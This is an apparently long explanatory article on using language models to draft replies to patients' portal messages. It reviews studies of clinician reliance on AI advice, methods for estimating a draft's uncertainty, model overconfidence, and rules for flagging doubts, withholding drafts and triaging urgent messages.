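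A busy clinic with messages like these questions would therefore save time only if its reviewers accepted many drafts unchanged. The comparison isn't exact, because the drafts that needed editing may have answered harder questions, which would have taken longer than 52 seconds to answer from scratch. Editing by giving GPT-4o instructions was slower still, at 85.3 seconds per edited answer, and in five cases GPT-4o carried out the instruction incorrectly, for instance by deleting the wrong sentence.

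### Answers that began as drafts were better on average

Answers that began as GPT-4o drafts still scored significantly higher for accuracy and completeness than those written from scratch, and lower for likely harm. Two other surgeons in the study rated each answer without knowing how it had been produced. Raters judged 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, compared with 7 of those edited directly and 5 of those edited by instruction.

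Length explains some of this. The surgeons' own answers averaged 90 characters, while those that began as drafts ran to more than 330. A very short answer is likely to leave something out, and the omission can be harmful. Raters gave poor marks for both accuracy and harm to an answer that told a patient to resume daily activities after surgery without mentioning any exceptions. One surgeon said that when writing from scratch she kept wondering whether she had forgotten something. A draft can help by reminding the doctor of the standard precautions, though it may also make them less likely to think of anything specific to the patient.

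The ratings also could not reveal a gradual shift in the advice, because a rater who would tolerate "one week" as an editor would probably tolerate it as a rater. The experiment had no condition in which GPT-4o's drafts went out unreviewed, so we don't know how much the surgeons' corrections added. In direct editing, the surgeons left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged, so most of the good scores there must have gone to GPT-4o's own text. But the corrections may have mattered a great deal to the patient who would otherwise have fasted for six hours.

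For general questions, then, a draft that an expert quickly reviews is probably better than a hurried reply written from scratch. The nine surgeons all worked for one hospital group and knew they were in a study, so the size of the benefit could be quite different elsewhere. The experiment also had no charts for GPT-4o to misread, so we can infer little from it about messages that depend on the chart.

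### How often physicians accept wrong advice

A larger experiment from August 2026 measured the benefit and harm of AI advice separately. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. CORA runs on the model Llama 4 Scout and cites medical sources.

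Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. Together they made 736 decisions, and the changes went in both directions:

| First answer | Right after seeing CORA's answer | Wrong after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right (521) | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong (215) | 110 | 105 |

The physicians could tell CORA's good advice from bad to some extent, but far from reliably. They switched to the correct answer in 64.3% of the 171 decisions where they had been wrong and CORA was right. In the 48 decisions where they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. They gave it up in the remaining third or so, mostly when they thought a cited source supported the wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues argue that this isn't automation bias, since physicians who blindly followed the AI would have kept hardly any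 of their correct answers.

A gain of almost 12 percentage points is large, and physicians using CORA corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right answer they changed to a wrong one. But that ratio depends on how many errors there were to correct. The questions were hard, and physicians got 29% of them wrong on their own. With CORA, they corrected 51% of their wrong answers and changed 4.4% of their right answers to wrong ones.

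If those two rates also applied to easier questions, where a clinician is right 95 times in 100, the AI would fix between two and three errors and introduce about four. The break-even point would be a clinician accuracy of about 92%. The rates would surely change on easier questions, because the AI would be wrong less often and clinicians would be more confident in their answers, so the true break-even point could be much higher. Still, many portal messages contain questions that the clinician would almost always get right. Drafts for those messages can prevent few medical errors, so the main question is how many they introduce.

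### From a diagnostic test to a patient's message

In both the dermatology experiment and message review, a physician has to decide whether to trust their own judgment or fluent text from a model. False reliance would therefore probably also occur with replies to patients. The one-third rate is much less likely to carry over, for several reasons.

The biggest difference is probably the order of events. The dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, so any initial anchoring was to their own opinion, and they had to abandon that opinion to follow bad advice. A portal reviewer usually sees the draft before settling on a reply and can let a wrong statement through without changing their mind. The rate of false reliance among portal reviewers could well be higher.

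The dermatologists also knew what to check, because each question had one correct answer and the experiment asked them to judge whether the sources supported CORA's choice. A draft might contain eight statements, one of them wrong. The reviewer isn't told which one to check, and the information that would reveal the error may be in the chart or known only to the patient. In the San Diego elbow case, there was no single correct reply, because another good doctor might have ordered the x-ray.

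Other differences could make clinicians who review messages less likely to let errors through. They often know the patient and know that the patient may act on the reply, whereas a mistake in the experiment hurt nobody. They can reject a draft and call the patient. Many of their messages are also much simpler than a specialist exam question, so a wrong answer would be easier to spot.

The frequency of errors also matters, though its effect is less clear. CORA was wrong on roughly one question in eight, which is often enough to keep people wary. People tend to check less carefully when they rarely find errors, so as drafting models improve, reviewers may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. If a model made half as many errors but its reviewers missed twice the share of them, the same number would reach patients.

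## How a drafting model can tell that it may be wrong

A reviewer with half a minute to check a draft of eight statements should spend it on the one most likely to be wrong. Software could point to that statement if it had a good estimate of how doubtful each one is. There are five main ways to get such an estimate. They need different information, ranging from the model's own output to the patient's full record, so they can find different errors.

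### Word probabilities

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software can record the probability of the one it picked. Recording this takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the probability.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) turned these numbers into an uncertainty score for each word in medical answers from GPT-4o-mini. A word's score is 1 minus the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a word with two tokens whose probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4 has a score of 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.4.

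*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains that this method fails to separate doubt about wording from doubt about meaning. A draft on ibuprofen could begin its advice with "avoid", "skip" or "don't take". If the model gives each a third of the probability, the score is about 0.67, although the patient would get the same advice every time.

The opposite error, in which an invented fact gets a very low uncertainty score, is more dangerous. It can happen because once a draft contains the words "your recent kidney test was", the next word is very likely to be "normal", whether or not the patient has had a test.

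### Confidence that the model states

A simpler method is to ask the model for a confidence percentage with each answer. This works with any model, but the model generates the percentage the same way as the rest of its text, so the percentage may have little to do with how often the model is right.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence score with each answer. GPT-5 got 82.8% right with an average confidence of 80.9%. GPT-4o got 78.4% right with an average confidence of 90.9%. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got only half right with an average confidence of 98.7%.

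Averages can hide errors that cancel out, so researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, often ten groups, and find the gap in each between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

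Here *n* is the total number of answers, *n*ₘ is the number in group *m*, and acc and conf are that group's accuracy and average confidence. For example, suppose a model's drafts contain 100 statements:

| Stated confidence | Statements | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 5, or 8 percentage points. On the exam questions, the ECE was 4.0 points for GPT-5, 11.9 for GPT-4o and 48.9 for Mistral-7B.

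Besides having a low ECE, a useful score has to rank wrong statements as more doubtful than right ones. In the table, 78 of the 100 statements are right, so a model that attached "78%" to every statement would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't help the reviewer decide which ones to check. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong statement gets a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

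### Agreement among repeated samples

When a model is uncertain about an answer, it often gives different answers to the same question. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method based on this idea. The software sends the same prompt several times, with the model set to vary its replies. It then groups replies that have the same meaning, using a second language model to judge whether two replies imply each other. Finally, it calculates how widely the replies are spread across the groups.

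*HalluScan* (2026) gives a version of the formula that needs only a count of the replies in each group:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\text{replies in group } k}{\text{all replies}}$$

Suppose the model answers the ibuprofen question ten times. Six replies advise the patient to avoid it, three tell her a short course is fine, and one asks about her kidneys and her dose first. The entropy is

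$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats.}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten replies agreed and ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten differed. *HalluScan* divides the entropy by that maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which here would be 0.39. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes another version, which weights each reply by the probability the model gave it.

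The 0.90 is a good reason to look at the draft again, but it doesn't show which group is right. The one reply that asks a question may be the best of the ten, and software that sent the majority answer would discard it.

Real drafts are harder to group than this example because each contains several statements. Two replies that agree about ibuprofen but differ about follow-up wouldn't imply each other, so almost every draft would look uncertain. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) avoids this by testing one claim at a time. The software sorts 25 new replies by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then calculates the entropy over the three groups. Our ten replies would split 3, 6 and 1 on the claim that a short course is fine, so the entropy would again be 0.90.

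Ten replies may also be too few. If a model gives a dangerous answer 10% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the ten replies will contain it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) treats the entropy as an estimate and adds samples until the estimate is good enough. This takes more computing, but the delay should matter little for portal messages, which usually wait a while before a reviewer opens them.

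The most serious limitation is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method only for wrong and arbitrary answers, which they call confabulations. If all ten replies assured the patient that her recent kidney test was normal, the entropy would be 0 even if that was wrong. This is a particular risk in portal drafting because every sample comes from the same prompt. If the prompt omits the date of her kidney test, the model may well make the same assumption about it in all ten replies.

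*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a perspective article, describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". It could help stop drafts whose meaning changes when the model is sampled again. But a hospital that trusted every low-entropy draft would let through errors the model makes consistently, and reviewers are likely to see those errors repeatedly and get used to them.

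### Probes of the model's internal states

As a model processes text, it represents each token in context as a large set of numbers. A probe is a small, separate network that uses these numbers to predict whether a statement is doubtful. *Semantic Entropy Probes* describes probes trained to predict the entropy that repeated sampling would give, so one pass through the model is enough.

In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that scores each claim separately. For each of 20,000 prompts, they had a model write one main answer and 20 varied ones. Another language model split the main answer into claims and checked whether each varied answer supported or contradicted them. A claim's target score was the share of contradictions among the varied answers that took a position on it. The probe learned to predict that score from the main answer alone, adding less than 3% to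 the model's processing time.

The scoring rule ignores replies that take no position, which is awkward for the ibuprofen question. Of the ten replies, six contradict the claim that a short course is fine, three support it, and one asks a question first. The rule leaves out the one that asks a question, so the claim scores 6/9, or 0.67. If nine replies asked a question and one approved the ibuprofen, the approval would score 0, meaning no doubt at all.

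Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model. Five people judged 2,000 claims and found 18.6% incorrect. The last column below gives the error rate after removing the 20% of claims that each method scored as most doubtful.

| Method | AUROC against agreement among samples | Errors among the remaining claims, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer | 0.526 | 16.8% |
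| Stated confidence | 0.593 | 16.4% |
| Word probabilities | 0.603 | 15.2% |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.808 | 16.1% |
| SPANUQ probe | 0.939 | 10.5% |

The human judgments are a better guide than the AUROC figures, which measure how well each method predicts disagreement among samples. That measure favours sampling and a probe trained to imitate it. Sampling did slightly worse than word probabilities on the human judgments, probably in part because this version of sampling gave the whole answer a single score, so it couldn't separate a wrong claim from the right ones around it.

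The probe was clearly the best method, but it still missed many errors. About 19 of every 100 claims were wrong. The probe removed 20 claims, including about 10 of the wrong ones, and left in the other 8 or 9 errors. A reviewer who checked only the flagged claims would therefore miss nearly half the errors, and about half the flags would be false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training scores don't detect errors that recur identically across samples. Human judges found that 5.8% of claims in the group with the least disagreement among samples were still wrong, which gives some idea of how common these errors are.

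A hospital can't easily add such a probe to Epic's tool, because the probe needs the model's internal states, which OpenAI doesn't give its customers. The hospital would have to run its own open model or rely on the vendor, and each new model would need a new probe. The questions also came from general sources such as trivia quizzes, so the probe could perform quite differently on patients' messages.

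### Checking each claim against the record

Checking each claim against the patient's record brings in outside evidence, whereas the methods so far depend on the model's own output or internal states. Software splits the draft into claims, searches the record for each one, and labels it as supported, contradicted or not found. Zhang and colleagues cite two earlier systems, FActScore and SAFE, that check claims against a knowledge source in this way. The outside source seems to matter, because when Zhang and colleagues had the model verify its own claims instead, the AUROC was only 0.625.

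In principle, this method can catch the errors that are hardest for a reviewer to see. It would flag an invented kidney result as not found, and flag a "severe" valve narrowing if the original note described it as moderate. The software needs to search the full record, because if it searches only the data in the prompt, it can't find anything that the prompt left out.

"Not found" doesn't always mean wrong, since the patient may have had a vaccine at a pharmacy that never told the clinic. A claim that matches the record can also mislead, as "Your last kidney test was normal" may when the test is 14 months old. Advice such as "a short course is fine" has no chart entry to match. The software checks only what the draft contains, so it can't flag a question that is missing. It is also usually another language model, so it can misread the record too.

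### Models often answer when they should decline

A model that recognised when information was missing would make some of this checking unnecessary. Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested for this ability in a second experiment on the same 500 questions. They replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted that option as correct.

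| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |

The fifth model, Llama 3, chose the option in 15.6% of cases. Its other figures are unreliable because its published rate of confident errors is higher than its published rate of all errors.

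GPT-5 declined only half as often as GPT-4o, but its stated confidence was more informative. Its confidence was about 12 points lower than on the original questions, and it stated confidence above 80% for only 23% of its wrong answers, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. But GPT-5's expected calibration error still rose from 4 points to 60. A hospital that measures calibration on complete questions therefore can't assume that the model will stay well calibrated when information is missing.

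Word probabilities also overstated GPT-4o's accuracy. The model gave its chosen answers an average probability of 88.3%, close to its stated confidence, but got 61.8% of the questions wrong. Two measures of confidence can therefore agree and both be far too high. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not make this comparison for GPT-5 because its interface did not provide the probabilities.

The experiment is only a rough guide to portal messages. The exam questions still contained all their clinical details, and only the right option was missing. A model that had worked out the right answer might reasonably have picked the closest remaining option, since "insufficient information" wasn't strictly true. A drafting model, by contrast, can write any answer but may lack a fact about the patient.

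Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the original questions, the strongest being that the information might be insufficient to make a diagnosis with certainty. Average confidence barely changed in GPT-5 and GPT-4o, which the researchers interpret as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But nothing was missing from these questions, and accuracy barely changed either, so the two models may have been right to ignore the warning. GPT-4o-mini responded somewhat. Its confident errors fell from 24.8% of answers to 16.2%, and its accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.2%.

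### How often current models guess

Newer models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in several fields, including health. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, which also include partial answers and refusals.

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). It was 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, it was 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

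A rate of 50% doesn't mean half of a model's answers are wrong. The published scores imply that, out of 100 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right and about 5 wrong, and Gemini 4 Argon gets 48 right and 2 wrong. For drafting, a model with fewer right answers might be the better choice if it guesses much less, because a reviewer can look up a missing answer more easily than they can notice a wrong one.

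These rates can also change suddenly between releases. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A hospital that upgrades its drafting model may therefore get very different behaviour from the same prompt. However, the test covers general facts, so a model that declines to guess at an obscure drug interaction might still assume that a patient's kidneys are healthy.

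### A test for facts that would change the answer

Detecting missing facts requires a test that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The software lists the facts that would change the answer, then checks whether the record has a recent enough value for each.

One way a model can find the facts its advice depends on is to draft the reply under different assumptions. Suppose it writes ten replies for a patient with normal kidney function, and all ten allow a short course of ibuprofen. Ten more for a patient with poor kidney function all advise against it. The entropy of the advice is 0 within each set but ln 2, or 0.69 nats, across all 20 replies, so all the disagreement comes from the difference in kidney function.

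Next, the software looks for the fact in the full record. The hospital's clinicians have to decide how old each kind of result can be, and the limit may depend on the drug. Suppose they accept kidney tests up to 12 months old for patients on lisinopril who ask about painkillers. This patient's last test was 14 months ago, so it is too old, however confident the draft sounds.

The same test covers other facts. Diuretics, which make the body pass more water, add to the strain that lisinopril and ibuprofen put on the kidneys, so the software should look for one on the medication list. For this patient, the results might be:

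| Fact that would change the answer | What the record holds | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | A result from 14 months ago, over the limit | A clinician orders a test or accepts the old result |
| Use of a diuretic | An up-to-date medication list with no diuretic | Nothing |
| Dose and number of days | Nothing | Someone asks the patient |
| Vomiting or drinking too little | Nothing | Someone asks the patient |

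This is more useful to a reviewer than "70% confident" because each row leads to a specific action. It also distinguishes a result that doesn't exist from one that the prompt omitted. With Ohio State's four-month limit on results, for example, only a check of the full record would have found the old test and its date.

The list may be incomplete, because a model that overlooks the patient's kidneys when it drafts the reply may also leave them off the list. Hospitals could reduce this risk by having pharmacists write lists for common questions, much as Emory writes prompt snippets for different kinds of message, but someone would have to keep the lists up to date. A list can also be too long. If the software flags every fact that could matter, nearly every draft will have a warning, and reviewers will learn to ignore the warnings.

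### Which method detects which doubt

No single method covers all the reasons a draft about ibuprofen might be wrong:

| Source of doubt | Best method | Why other methods can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The record has no recent kidney test | Test for facts that would change the answer | All the samples may assume healthy kidneys |
| The record lists a diuretic, but the prompt doesn't | The same test, run on the full record | The model never receives the fact |
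| Only the patient knows the dose | The same test, which leads to a question | The record has nothing to compare with the draft |
| Doctors disagree about a few low doses | Repeated samples, with the patient's facts held fixed | The answer isn't in the record |
| The draft invents a kidney result | Check of each claim against the record | An invented sentence can have high word probabilities |
| The draft gets a medical fact wrong | Probe or repeated samples if the error varies, or a check against a drug reference if it doesn't | The patient's record doesn't contain general medical facts |

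Stated confidence and word probabilities take little enough compute to add as a further signal, though they are not the best method for any row. Displaying such scores is a separate problem, since Villavicencio and colleagues found that word-level scores made people agree with the AI more often.

The order of the checks matters too. If the model samples replies before anyone has looked for the missing facts, a 6–3–1 split could mean only that some replies assume healthy kidneys and others don't. Once the kidney result, dose and other facts are filled in, any remaining split must come from disagreement among doctors or from the model, and entropy can't distinguish the two. A second model that splits in the same way would be only weak evidence that doctors disagree, because both models may have learned the same mistake from similar text.

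## Whether to state uncertainty in the reply, in a note to the clinician, or by withholding the draft

For the ibuprofen question, these checks would show that the kidney test is old, the dose is unknown and doctors disagree on one point. The patient can say how many tablets she plans to take, but a clinician would have to order a new blood test.

A sensible principle is to show each doubt to the person who can act on it. The clinician reviewing the draft can open the chart, order a test or look up a drug before the message is sent, so doubts that these steps can settle belong in a note beside the draft that the patient never sees. If only the patient knows a fact, the AI should ask for it in the draft. If the doubt is about a drug and research hasn't settled it, the AI should tell the patient, who has to decide whether to take the drug.

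### A rule for placing each doubt

| What is in doubt | Where the doubt goes |
|---|---|
| Whether the message is urgent | To a clinician at once, without waiting for a draft |
| An answer where a likely error would be grave and hard to spot | A withheld draft: the system offers no draft and gives the reason |
| A fact that only the patient has | A question in the draft |
| The record, or the model's own answer | A reviewer note |
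| Unsettled medicine that bears on the patient's choice | The reply, in plain words |

The software would work down the table and stop drafting if either of the top two rows applied. The other three rows can all apply to the same message. This rule is a proposal that none of the pilots described so far has tested.

Busy reviewers will skip some notes, so the rule should also require that the draft be safe to send even if nobody reads the note. A draft that says "Please hold off on ibuprofen for now" meets that condition, but one that says "A short course is fine" and mentions the old kidney test only in the note does not.

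*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides some evidence for separating missing facts from unsettled medicine. HealthBench is a large set of AI answers to health questions, graded by physicians. The paper covers 8,526 graded cases that other physicians had already labelled by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, and in 13.4% of cases where only the medicine was unsettled, almost the same as the 13.2% rate where nothing was uncertain.

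So missing information seems to divide clinicians more than unsettled medicine does, and someone can usually supply the missing information. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The graders were also judging whether an answer met a set criterion, so they may have agreed that an answer should admit the medicine is unsettled while disagreeing about what to do for the patient.

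### How patients respond to stated uncertainty

Doctors sometimes leave out uncertainty because they expect it to worry patients or make patients trust them less. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, tested this with 111 members of the UK public. Each person watched two videos of the same consultation, about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor openly discussed uncertainty about the diagnosis in one video and didn't mention it in the other.

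About 64% of people preferred the more uncertain doctor (95% confidence interval 55% to 73%). The video of that doctor worried them more, by 1.14 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but did not lower their trust in the doctor or their view of the doctor's competence.

This is moderately good evidence for telling patients in the reply when the medicine is unsettled. The participants weren't worried about their own symptoms, though, and three-quarters had degrees. A portal message also lacks a doctor's tone of voice, and the patient can't immediately ask what "uncertain" means. Cox and colleagues cite other research in which uncertainty about treatment options, which is closer to the ibuprofen question, may have lowered satisfaction.

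More than a third of the participants preferred the doctor who sounded sure. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* found eleven publications that advise clinicians to acknowledge uncertainty openly, and three that suggest basing how much they say about it on the patient. A drafting model has little basis for making that adjustment, but a reviewer who knows the patient can make it by softening or cutting a sentence.

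### Why clinicians add hedges to notes and cut them from replies

The largest study of how clinicians edit hedges concerns visit notes drafted by software that listens to the consultation. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the draft and final versions of 62,811 note sections from University of California Health, which was piloting two commercial systems.

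In 4,803 sections, clinicians added a hedge when they reworded text that had none. In 3,135, they removed every hedge from the text they replaced. Their most common swap was changing "likely" to "possibly", which they did 71 times.

Clinicians' edits tended to shift the text towards doubt, but only modestly. Where a change of hedges altered how certain the text sounded, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. In 84% of sections, the replaced text had no hedge before or after, often because the clinician had replaced little or nothing. Clinicians also made the replaced passages 43% longer on average, while the number of hedges in them rose by 49%, so the number of hedges per word hardly changed. The list of hedge words included "or" and "if", which often have nothing to do with doubt, and the comparison left out more than 200,000 sentences that clinicians deleted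 outright.

The eye surgeons who worked with Sharma and colleagues did the opposite, cutting cautions from GPT-4o's answers to patients.

The two groups were writing for different readers. Other clinicians read a visit note, often to decide which test to order next, and "possibly" and "likely" can lead them to different decisions. The diagnosis may still be open when the doctor signs the note. Clinicians in earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite said hedges also offer some legal protection. The surgeons, by contrast, were telling patients what to do after a routine operation, and most of the questions had a standard answer.

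The drafts probably had different faults too. Note-writing software works from a conversation in which the doctor may have spoken plainly, so its drafts could easily contain too few hedges, while GPT-4o's cataract answers contained too many. Both groups may have been correcting towards the same level of certainty. A hospital that told its drafting model to hedge less would improve its answers about swimming after surgery, but might worsen its messages about an unclear scan.

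A model's spontaneous hedges are a poor guide to where it is likely to be wrong. *MRI-Eval* (2026) tested four models on questions about the physics and operation of MRI scanners. Across 5,460 free-text answers, hedges predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). This result may not hold for patients' questions, but the model should hedge in a reply only when a check has found a reason for doubt, such as a guideline that leaves the matter open.

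### How models turn "possible" into "definite"

When a model rewrites a record for a patient, it can lose a doubt that the record states clearly. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured this in *Possible or Definite?*, using 1,200 hospital documents, including discharge summaries, scan reports and pathology reports. They used software to find 9,184 clinical statements and sort them into five levels of certainty by the words around them, from "no evidence of" through "likely" and "possible" to "rule out". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, all released in 2025, then rewrote each document for patients and summarised it for the next clinician.

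Each model did both tasks twice, once with a basic prompt and once with added instructions, including one not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The figures below are ranges across the three models and cover only findings that remained in the output.

| Task and prompt | Kept the original level of certainty | Became a definite claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting for patients, basic prompt | 34–39% | 43–45% |
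| Rewriting for patients, added instructions | 43–48% | 34–40% |
| Summary for a clinician, basic prompt | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for a clinician, added instructions | 56–63% | 24–29% |

With the basic prompt, the models kept the original certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five findings into definite claims. They hardly ever added doubt. The instructions improved summaries by 12 to 19 percentage points, but improved patient versions, which are closer to what a drafting model writes, by only 7 to 10.

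The true rate of harmful changes is probably lower. About 35% of the marked findings were plain negatives such as "no evidence of pneumonia". If the scoring looked for the same set phrases in the output, it would have counted a correct rewording such as "you don't have pneumonia" as an error. Two reviewers who checked a sample also found that the software had marked only 82% of findings correctly. Newer or larger models may also do better.

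When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash short passages and asked how much certainty each expressed, it was right 78% of the time. It could often recognise a hedge that it would have dropped while rewriting. A separate check after drafting could therefore compare each finding in the draft with the record and put any mismatch in the reviewer note. This check would miss some mismatches, since the model was weakest at recognising "possible".

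### Hard cases for the rule

A clinician's considered doubt about a patient's condition is part of the answer and should go in the reply. If a patient asks about a chest scan on which the radiologist wrote "possible pneumonia", the reply should express the same degree of certainty, because the doubt affects what the patient should watch for. The note should quote the report's exact phrase so that the reviewer can compare it with the reply. Doubt about whether the record is complete or current should go only in the note.

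When repeated samples from the model disagree and it's unclear whether doctors would disagree too, the software should by default put the uncertainty in a note to the clinician. If the uncertainty were in the reply, the patient might think doctors disagree when the model was simply wrong. The reply should state it only when a guideline or literature review shows that the question is open.

Sometimes two rows of the table conflict. If a message about a 15-year-old may have come from her mother, only the sender can say who wrote it, so the rule seems to call for a question. But a draft that asks who is writing and also mentions the girl's contraception could break her confidence before the sender answers. A reviewer could easily miss that, so the system should withhold the draft and give the reason. If the record holds nothing confidential that bears on the message, a draft with a question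 is enough.

Each question can also delay the answer by a day, and *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* found that models ask questions poorly. The AI should include only questions whose answers would change the advice, and should explain what to do in the meantime. If a safe answer needs five questions, a phone call would be quicker.

### When to withhold a draft

Withholding is the most expensive option, since the clinician gets no help at all. A hospital can weigh it with a simple test and withhold the draft if

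$$p \times m \times H > B$$

Here *p* is the chance that the draft contains a serious error, *m* is the chance that the reviewer misses it, *H* is the harm if it reaches the patient, and *B* is the value of the draft. *H* and *B* need the same unit, such as minutes of a clinician's time.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2% of drafts for one type of message contain a serious error, reviewers miss half of these, and each missed error does harm equivalent to losing 200 minutes of clinician time. The expected harm is 0.02 × 0.5 × 200, or 2 minutes per draft. If a draft saves 1 minute, which is a generous estimate given the results of the live pilots, the hospital should withhold it.

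This version is unfair to the draft, because clinicians also make serious errors when they write alone. If *q* is the chance of such an error in an unaided reply, the test becomes

$$(p \times m - q) \times H > B$$

If clinicians working alone make a serious error in 0.4% of these replies, the draft adds (0.01 − 0.004) × 200, or 1.2 minutes of harm, and the hospital should still withhold it. If they make one in 0.6%, the draft adds only 0.8 minutes and is worth offering. For general questions like the eye surgeons', where unaided answers were harmful more often, the added harm can be negative, so drafts would be worth having even if they saved no time.

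A reviewer note can also change the result by lowering *m*. If a note about the doubtful statement cut the share of errors that clinicians miss from 50% to 20%, *p* × *m* would fall to 0.4%, the same as the unaided error rate. The draft would then add no harm, and the hospital should offer it with the note. Withholding therefore makes most sense when a note wouldn't help clinicians catch many more errors.

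Suppose a patient asks what dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, to restart after surgery, and the plan is in a scanned letter that the system can't read. Any ordinary dose would look plausible in the draft, and the wrong one could cause a clot or a bleed. The reviewer has to find the letter anyway, so a draft would save almost no time. A useful explanation for withholding it would be: "No draft was written because the warfarin plan may be in the surgeon's scanned letter, which the system cannot read."

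The test's weak point is that hospitals don't know most of the numbers it uses. With the figures above and an unaided error rate of 0.4%, the draft is worth showing only if reviewers miss fewer than 45% of serious errors, and none of the live pilots measured the share they miss. The value of *p* must also be specific to the message, because a single average would lead the hospital to withhold every draft or none.

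The choice of *H* is partly ethical, because the patient suffers the harm while the clinic saves the time. Two hundred minutes seems low for an error that puts someone in hospital. If *H* were 2,000 minutes, a draft that saves one minute could add at most one serious error per 2,000 replies. Clinicians and patients should probably set *H* together, before anyone works out how many drafts it would rule out.

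### Urgent messages need a separate route

The top row of the table depends on recognising urgent messages, which current models do badly. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged each message and found a safety hazard in 165 of them. The models' prompts included instructions to put safety first and to escalate when in doubt. GPT-5.5 caught 53 of the hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3.

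A more sensitive screen caught 85.5% of the hazards, but it flagged 729 of every 1,000 messages. Flagging that many at random would have caught about 73%, so the screen was only a little better than chance. These patients had unusually high needs, averaging about four emergency visits a year, and the models saw one message at a time without the chart. Newer models with access to the chart may do better. The physicians agreed closely on which messages were hazardous, so disagreement among them doesn't fully explain the low scores.

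Basu and colleagues concluded that no tool they tested was accurate enough to triage messages without a physician. A hospital therefore can't treat the lack of a flag as a sign that a message can wait. Someone has to look at new messages soon after they arrive. Software can help by sorting them, since people still read a message that is sorted wrongly, only later. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) describes models trained to pick the more urgent of two portal messages, then used to order a whole inbox. Two small models trained this way sorted messages better than untrained models of the same size, scoring 15 and 16 points higher on the study's measures.

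If the software suspects an emergency, it should alert a clinician without showing a draft, because a calm draft could make the problem look less urgent than the patient's own words did.

### Three replies to the ibuprofen question

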